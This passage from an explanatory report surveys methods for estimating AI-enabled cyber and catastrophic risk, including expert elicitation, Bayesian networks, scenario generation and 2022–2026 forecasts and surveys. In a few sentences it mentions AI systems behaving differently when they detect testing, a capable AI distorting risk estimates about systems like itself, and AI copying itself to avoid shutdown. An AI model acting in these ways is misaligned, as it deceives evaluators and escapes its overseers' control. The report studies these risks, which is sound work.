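| Risk factor | Best AI of October 2025 | Most likely value | AI that solves both benchmarks | Most likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3.7 to 58 | 12 | 5.1 to 64 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 to 588 | 215 | 72 to 712 | 250 |
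| Probability of success | 0.4% to 15% | 1.6% | 1.3% to 18% | 4.4% |
| Loss per year | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $103 million | $30 million to $2.9 billion | $196 million |

The range in the last row expresses uncertainty about the average annual loss, not variation from year to year. An official also can't compare the $1.75 billion directly with SB 53's $1 billion limit, because the model adds up many attacks that each cost about $1 million, while the law addresses catastrophic events.

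The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two levels of AI, but the 95th percentile for the October 2025 systems is about 200 times the 5th. The two levels are therefore hard to tell apart from their ranges alone. The increase may still be less uncertain than the losses themselves, because much of the uncertainty, such as over the number of ransomware groups, affects both levels alike. The NRC made a similar point in 1979 when it let its staff use PRA to compare designs but not to establish a system's absolute failure probability.

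The results depended more on whether the experts were human or simulated by a language model than on the level of AI. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply, so if three quantities were each 70% lower, their product would be about 37 times lower. For this scenario, the human experts expected AI to increase the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as much. The humans' distribution also had a much heavier upper tail.

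Some of the human answers were odd too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same value for every task, regardless of difficulty. Of the experts whose guesses were far from the group's, some gave wide ranges, as one would hope, but others were confident.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that unreliable AI tools might hinder attackers. But Murray and colleagues also found that the estimates without AI had long upper tails. The simulated experts often replaced these estimates with narrower, more symmetrical distributions, which lowered the mean. At least part of the apparent safety benefit therefore comes from a language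 model making its ranges too narrow.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other specialists could identify any they think are wrong. However, an official shown only the sentence "AI will double ransomware losses to $196 million" could not know that no human expert had supplied the figure.

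### Dependent stages, omitted routes and anchoring

Murray and colleagues allow for dependence between stages by asking experts for the chance that each step succeeds if the previous one has. The shared benchmark scores also reflect some of the tendency of an AI's abilities to improve together. The method does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easy attacks should attract more people. Suppose there are either 10 or 50 attackers, with equal probability, and the chance of success is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. If each attacker tries once, the expected number of successes is 1.8 if the two factors are independent and 2.6 if the high values always occur together. Drawing all the factors from one expert at a time captures part of this effect, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to do well.

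Modelling every link between parameters would be laborious. Jackson and colleagues note that five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten have 45. Someone has to estimate each correlation, usually without data, so a smaller model with fewer links may be more reliable than a detailed one.

Omitted routes are harder to deal with. Models of this kind often include a "leak" term, the probability that the harm happens in some way the analysts left out. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If the modelled route has a 3% chance of success and all the others together have 5%, the true probability is about 8%, and most of it is missing from the model. Breaking an attack into finer steps can make this worse, because experts judging a single step can't account for unlisted methods as they might when judging the whole attack. The model probably also omits rare, extremely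 costly attacks. The experts give their uncertainty about average damage, which Murray and colleagues expect to understate the risk if a few disasters account for much of the total.

They defend the focus on familiar attacks by arguing that entirely new ones will probably make up a small share of the risk over the next 12 months. This may be true of ordinary crime, but it is a weak defense for anyone using the models to rule out a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would more likely come from a new kind of attack.

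The reviewers of the estimates without AI received a finished model, so they may have anchored on it, meaning they stayed close to the numbers they had already seen. To test this, Murray and colleagues altered three of the 12 probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person, and a reviewer who notices a planted error may still accept a figure that is wrong by a factor of two. Asking several experts to build models separately would be a better safeguard but much more expensive.

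### A Bayesian network for setting thresholds

Many AI companies have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards or hold back a model. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues found that the thresholds for cyberattacks often depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". Some developers have been more specific. Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and an early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a doubling of the speed of key tasks, which the company later removed. Most of the thresholds are yes-or-no tests of a model's abilities and do not include a probability of harm.

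Jackson and colleagues propose estimating that probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity with a few possible states and arrows show which quantities influence others. Each node with incoming arrows has a table giving the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it.

A small invented network shows how this works. One node is an AI's skill at writing deceptive messages, with a 30% chance of being high. Another is the strength of companies' defenses, with a 60% chance of being strong. Both influence whether losses from fraud cross a threshold:

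| | Strong defenses | Weak defenses |
|---|---|---|
| High skill | 10% | 50% |
| Low skill | 1% | 5% |

Weighting the four cells by their probabilities gives a 10% chance of crossing the threshold. If a new test shows that the AI's skill is high, the chance rises to 26%. If companies then strengthen their defenses, it falls back to 10%. Analysts can also use the network to infer the AI's skill from the losses. If losses cross the threshold and nobody has tested the AI, the probability that its skill is high rises from 30% to 81%.

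Jackson and colleagues propose a model whose final node has states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The inputs include how realistic and personalized the messages are, how far attackers can automate their work, and how many attacks occur. One input node, the increase in phishing that AI makes possible, has four states.

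Filling in such a node takes a lot of interpretation. Jackson and colleagues cite an industry group that counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier. The count does not measure how much of the increase came from AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats that help sell their products.

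Where data are scarce, analysts can treat an expert's estimate as a number of imaginary observations and combine them with the real ones. Suppose an expert thinks that 10% of attacks succeed, but 12 of 40 real attacks did. If the estimate counts as 20 observations, the combined figure is 23%. If it counts as 200, the figure is 13%. Jackson and colleagues suggest setting this weight by the expert's confidence. That would be a mistake unless someone had first tested the expert, because Cooke's studies showed that many experts are overconfident, and their estimates would get the most weight.

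A network is easy to revise and its assumptions are visible, so it is a good tool for finding out what a company's threshold depends on, but it cannot supply the threshold. Jackson and colleagues accept that society must decide what is intolerable, and their sample threshold still refers to a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". Someone also has to decide how probable "intolerable" may become before a developer must act, because two companies could use the same network and evidence but stop at different probabilities, such as 5% and 50%.

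### Imagining scenarios before estimating them

All these methods need a list of scenarios. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this list is the main weakness of risk analysis for advanced AI. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts have to imagine an event in the last group before they can assign it a probability.

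In the model, which comes from insurance, catastrophes arrive at random at some average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. Suppose that known types of AI incident cost $10 million per year, and that a type no one has seen would occur on average once in 1,000 years and cost $100 billion. The unseen type adds an expected $100 million per year, so an analyst who relied only on past incidents would miss about 91% of the expected loss.

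Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and costs. The groups would repeat the process, and decision makers would receive a summary. American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. The government gives insurers a precise description of an imaginary attack, including the street corner and wind direction, and asks what they would have to pay.

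Separating the groups makes sense, since people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it likely. Details help an underwriter work out the losses and can expose inconsistencies in a story, which is why Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency. But every added detail makes a scenario less probable, even though it often makes the scenario feel more plausible. An attack on a particular corner on a particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening, so the underwriters have to estimate the probability of the whole class of similar attacks, and somebody has to decide how wide that class is.

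The list of scenarios will never be complete. Searching for new ones in rounds is still better than setting the leak term, the probability assigned to unlisted scenarios, to zero, and the number found in each round would give officials some idea of how many might be left.

### Checking the models and deciding who owns them

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and colleagues) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and identifies validation as one of the least developed areas. Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no comparable record exists for AI catastrophes, and models of AI catastrophe are meant to help prevent the events that would create one.

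The specialists discussed partial checks, such as varying each input to see which ones change the answer, or testing whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. These checks measure a risk model's consistency, and a consistent model can still be wrong. Controlled trials provide better evidence. Researchers can give novices a security exercise with and without an AI system and compare the improvement with the risk model's estimate for that step. Such trials are expensive, cover only existing systems, and can't reproduce an attack by a government.

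Benchmarks also become less useful once the best systems solve nearly every task. The score no longer distinguishes between those systems, and a risk model built on it cannot reflect further progress. This is a serious limitation for the cyber models, whose scale ends at an AI that solves both benchmarks. The specialists also worried that developers might train systems to do well on particular tests, and that systems might behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

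Using an AI system to simulate experts raises another difficulty, because the system would be helping to estimate the danger of systems like itself. Its answers reflect its training, and a more capable system might have reasons to distort them. Because qualified human experts are scarce, Jackson and colleagues do not rule out simulated ones, but they want human oversight and much more testing.

Workshop participants nearly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models may give different estimates of annual damage but show the same safeguard reducing it most, which may be all a decision maker needs to know. That shared result is weaker evidence if both models depend on the same benchmarks and the same few experts. Many current models cover only part of the possible harm, so their results are better read as lower bounds. A company can use a lower bound to help decide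 which danger to tackle first, but not to show that a system is safe enough to release.

Some participants thought developers should have to produce at least a basic risk model, which outside evaluators could then challenge or extend. An organization that sells services to a developer should not also audit that developer's risk model. Reactor regulation works similarly, in that owners submit assessments and the NRC reviews them, though the NRC can draw on decades of shared failure data and its own plant models.

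Participants also considered an international body like the IPCC, which would compare and summarize independent models. They noted that governments have pressed the IPCC towards cautious conclusions, and that AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to press the new body in the same way.

AI risk models are harder to publish openly than reactor models were, because a detailed model of an attack could help an attacker. The participants favored publishing the general findings and giving the scenarios and numbers only to trusted technical bodies. This would help protect the public, but people would have to rely on those bodies, since most outsiders could not check which choices had produced the result.

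## Probabilities of AI catastrophe from surveys and forecasters

A risk model covers only the scenarios its builders included, but officials and journalists usually want the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by any route. The quickest way to get an estimate is to ask people. Answers from 2026 range from well under 1% to more than 20%, and much of that spread comes from differences between the questions.

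### Three estimates from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of its ninth round, from May and June 2026. The median expert put the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe by 2050 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period at 2%. The median was 1% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI a capable assistant to human workers, and 5% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks.

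In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began publishing forecasts from language models. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) takes the median of four leading models' answers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models forecast a 6% chance of a similar catastrophe by 2050.

The highest figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. It gathered anonymous estimates from 272 specialists over three rounds, covering 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to new weapons. For 18 of the 24, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years was at least 10%, assuming no new measures against AI risks. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people,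 cost more than $100 billion or caused a global collapse of democracy.

| Forecast | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Statistic | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | Median | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP, slow progress | The same | The same | Median | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP, rapid progress | The same | The same | Median | 1% | 5% | 10% |
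| LEAP, smaller event | The same | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Median | – | 62% | – |
| AIRO | Four language models, September 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of people | Median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Delphi study | Specialists in AI risk, September–November 2025 | One kind of AI risk kills over 1 million, costs over $100 billion or does comparable harm | Mean | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks | – | – |

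### How far definitions explain the gaps

LEAP's threshold for deaths is ten percent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which is about 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. A risk in the Delphi study could also count as catastrophic without killing anyone. A loss of $100 billion over five years is plausible, since the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025 alone, though AI played no part in much of that.

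The LEAP experts' estimates depended heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. They gave a 62% chance to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, which is 31 times the chance they gave to the larger catastrophe. They also estimated a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 16% chance by 2031. The highest average in the Delphi study was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as designing weapons or copying themselves.

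Most of the gap between 0.3% and 21.5% therefore comes from how a catastrophe is defined. Some of the gap remains unexplained, because the 16% estimate is lower than the 21.5% even though it covers every kind of AI-driven event and requires only 50 deaths, while the 21.5% is for one risk out of 24 and requires a million. The Delphi study also counts harm to rights and democracy, which may explain part of the rest.

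The results also depend on the choice of statistic. LEAP reports medians, while the Delphi study reports means. A few very high estimates can raise a mean a lot, as the fifth earthquake specialist's estimate did in the earlier example.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. The combined probability depends on how correlated they are. With a probability of exactly 10% for each risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together.

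Differences in definition can't explain why AIRO's figure for 2050 is three times LEAP's, because the two questions are nearly the same. The four models' forecasts also vary, ranging from 1.5% to 7.5% with a median of 6%. Given that median and maximum, three of the forecasts must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so the lowest is at most a third of any of the others.

The reason to listen to the models is that in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objects that the test contains only yes-or-no questions. This objection matters little here because AIRO's question about catastrophe is also a yes-or-no question. A more serious problem is that nobody can score a model's forecasts of global catastrophes, and the models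 may simply have absorbed the opinions of people who write about AI risk.

### Who answered the questions

LEAP chose its experts for their standing in their fields. At its launch in 2025 the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Their forecasts of AI progress hardly differed by profession.

For their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts who work on AI risk, found through a database and other participants' suggestions, and 163 of them, or 20%, completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Each participant rated only the risks they knew well, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Someone who has spent years studying AI weapons probably knows more about them than an economist does, but may also have chosen the subject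 because it seemed frightening. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

The survey presents its averages as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. It uses 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks, and a small change in the definitions could move some risks across it. The survey set a formal test of consensus for its other parts but not for these probabilities, and the experts disagreed most about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. It would therefore be wrong to describe the 10% as an expert consensus.

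The universities dropped much of this caution when they presented the result to the public. The University of Queensland (2026) announced "at least a 10 per cent chance of more than one million deaths", more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A hurried reader may remember only the deaths, but an expert thinking only of financial losses could have given the same answer. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That may be true, but an average of opinions is much weaker evidence that the risk exceeds a limit than a calculation from failure records would be.

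### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had tried a more elaborate method four years earlier. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts, worked in teams and tried to change one another's minds. The organizers offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to reward participants, the rewards for long-range questions depended on how well each person predicted the other participants' forecasts.

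| Median forecast in 2022 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The tournament experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice those of LEAP's experts in 2026, even though AI advanced much faster after 2022 than the tournament's participants had expected. The two panels consisted of different people. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity. The fall from 5% to 2% is therefore weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

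The briefing material may also have influenced the answers. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four of them were exactly 5%.

A separate test on members of the public showed how strongly the wording of a question can affect the answer. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for it as "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second.

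The new version of the question changed both the format and the examples, so the comparison doesn't show which had more effect. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people believe. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those feel like small percentages, while a list of rare accidents may suggest that extinction should be rated as rare too. Most respondents probably had no settled belief for either question to measure. The effect on experts may be smaller because they have usually thought about the subject for longer, but a survey that uses only one format cannot detect it.

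### Two groups who could not persuade each other

After the tournament, the institute brought together people who disagreed about AI to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking to one another. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

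During the study, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement. The groups agreed that there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important fields by 2100.

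The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. They gave similar probabilities to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, with the concerned group at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

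Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most useful was an independent evaluator finding that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average.

An official who wants a single number could pool the two medians. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

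- odds for the concerned group: 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25
- odds for the skeptics: 0.0012 ÷ 0.9988 = 0.0012
- geometric mean: √(0.25 × 0.0012) = 0.0173
- as a probability: 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173 = 1.7%

The choice of pooling rule therefore changes the answer by a factor of six, and neither group believes either figure. The arithmetic mean is easier to defend here, because the groups have incompatible views of the future and one of them is probably badly wrong. But it weights the groups equally only because the institute recruited 11 people for each. With three skeptics for every concerned participant, the arithmetic mean would give 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds would give less than 0.5%. The project studied disagreement, and its organizers never meant the groups to represent the balance of expert opinion.

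### A question about other people's answers

A summary can also misstate what a survey asked. In its first report on LEAP, in November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

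The difference is easy to miss. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose the rapid scenario anyway. The same belief can then produce three answers:

- The expert's own probability of rapid progress is 20%.
- The average share of the panel that the expert expects to choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%.
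- The single most likely share is 10%.

Participants on an online forum noticed the mismatch, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the wrong question. Nobody knows how many others did the same. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The institute had a good reason to ask about the panel's future votes. Votes are easy to count, whereas nobody could score a direct forecast if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. One critic suggested asking for both forecasts, so that researchers could score the vote forecast and report the direct one as the experts' belief.

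The 2026 forecasts of catastrophe do not have this problem, because the experts made each one assuming that a given scenario occurs. But to combine the 5% for rapid progress with the 1% for slow progress, an official would need the probability of each scenario, and the 23% is not such a probability.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Better questions would not answer every objection to these estimates. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay for AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments should not base decisions on any of these numbers. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and they consider three ways a forecaster might provide one.

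Extinction by AI has no good reference class, meaning a set of similar cases from which to estimate its probability. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither shows whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people or lose control of it. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure, but only for current technology.

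A forecaster could instead use a theory to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, such as an asteroid killing most of humanity. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur. No comparable theory links today's AI to human extinction, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

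The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a thought experiment in which one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly exaggerates very rare dangers. If the two forecast separate sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better. Their methods give different answers for only about one event in a hundred, and the answers differ only slightly even then, so chance can easily outweigh the difference in their scores.

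This overstates the difficulty. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects them almost equally, and about 110,000 forecasts are enough under the same scoring rule. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,100 are enough. Researchers could therefore test whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers in general. They still could not show that skill in forecasting floods or bank failures, for example, carries over to AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

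Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on forecasters who assign zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose higher numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why the figures might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on the people asking for restrictions. That rule is reasonable for a political debate, but it can't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

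Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay more than two years later because they thought such probabilities were influencing public debate more than ever. In a new preface, they say that they support forecasting in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan even advises LEAP. Both object to people turning vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

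### Replies to the objection

One reply is that officials still rely on probabilities when they refuse to state them. A reader who commented on the original essay pointed out that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a judgement about probability without a reference class.

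Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and prevent an AI disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 1,000. An official who rejects it because the danger is too remote is acting as if the chance were lower than that. Estimates of 2% and 20% are both far above this threshold, so the official doesn't need to choose between them.

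The reply is weaker for drastic policies. If a long halt to AI development cost $1 trillion, the threshold would be 10%, in the middle of the range over which experts disagree. The forecasts would then give a government little help with the kind of decision for which it most needs them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their critic reasonably adds that officials should also check how those policies would perform if the risk were high.

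In another reply, Hickman (2024) argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that words such as "negligible" hide disagreements that numbers would reveal. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, imagines one person who puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first gives a large cyberattack that uses AI a 1% chance, and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in 1,000, while the second would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

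The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of arriving at an estimate of one in 1,000 already contributes one in 100,000 to today's estimate, ten times the one in a million that the person claims. This mistake supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the two people had called the risk "negligible" and "serious".

Hickman also points out that researchers can track whose short-term predictions about AI are right, and stop trusting people who are repeatedly surprised by its progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. The 2022 tournament has now provided a first test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are known. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the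 experts 24.6%. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the groups were about equally accurate, so this result is only a weak reason to prefer the experts, who were also more worried about extinction. Individual participants in both groups did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The most accurate participants were no more or less worried about long-term risks than the least accurate. Short-term accuracy can be measured, as Hickman says, but so far it doesn't show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

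These replies successfully defend writing probabilities down, especially for comparing policies or finding out why people disagree, but they don't supply the evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor asked for. LEAP's median of 2% describes its experts' views well, and an official may have nothing better, but it lacks the kind of support that a reactor's estimated accident frequency gets from thousands of recorded pump failures.

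### Personal figures from AI companies

The most widely quoted probability in September 2026 came from one person, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

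Hubinger and the LEAP experts disagree by more than their figures show, because the figures are for different events. Hubinger was talking about the death of everyone by about 2036, while LEAP asked about the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. The median LEAP expert put the chance of that lesser disaster at only 2%, or 5% if progress is rapid, even with 14 more years for it to happen.

Reports soon altered the claim. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and applies it to "this decade", although the article itself correctly names Hubinger and gives the period as the next decade. If the annual risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030. The Financial Express explained in *'AI could kill all humans'* that the figure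 was Hubinger's personal view, and Anthropic had adopted no such estimate. Hubinger later posted that the risk from current models was low and that the worry was about AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people.

Other well-known estimates are just as hard to compare. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collected several, which people in the industry call p(doom), and noted that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave 99.99% and Elon Musk about 20%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, called doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 10% to 25%, which Scribner describes as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it described Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction.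 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gave 10% to 20% and added that anyone who offers such a number is making a wild guess.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, used Narayanan and Kapoor's argument to criticize Hubinger's estimate, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign". This describes the method fairly, because Hubinger published no model, range or record of earlier forecasts, so nobody else can check how much of the 10% comes from evidence. Shendruk also gave the deadline as 2030, the same kind of mistake as in the newspaper's summary.

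Leaving out the number does not solve the problem. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, another prominent AI safety researcher, warned in the same week of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. That phrase could describe a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Hubinger's statement at least shows officials that he disagrees with most of LEAP's experts.

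People inside AI companies may also know things that outside experts do not. The International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. This could mean that people worry more as they see more evidence, or that Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, hires and promotes people who were already worried. The computer scientist Wendy Hall suspected that some of the warnings were publicity before the companies sell shares to the public, while Coxon claimed that executives sound calmer in public than in private. An official cannot tell from the percentage which of them is right. Evidence from the companies' internal tests would help more, because other specialists could examine it and make their own estimates.
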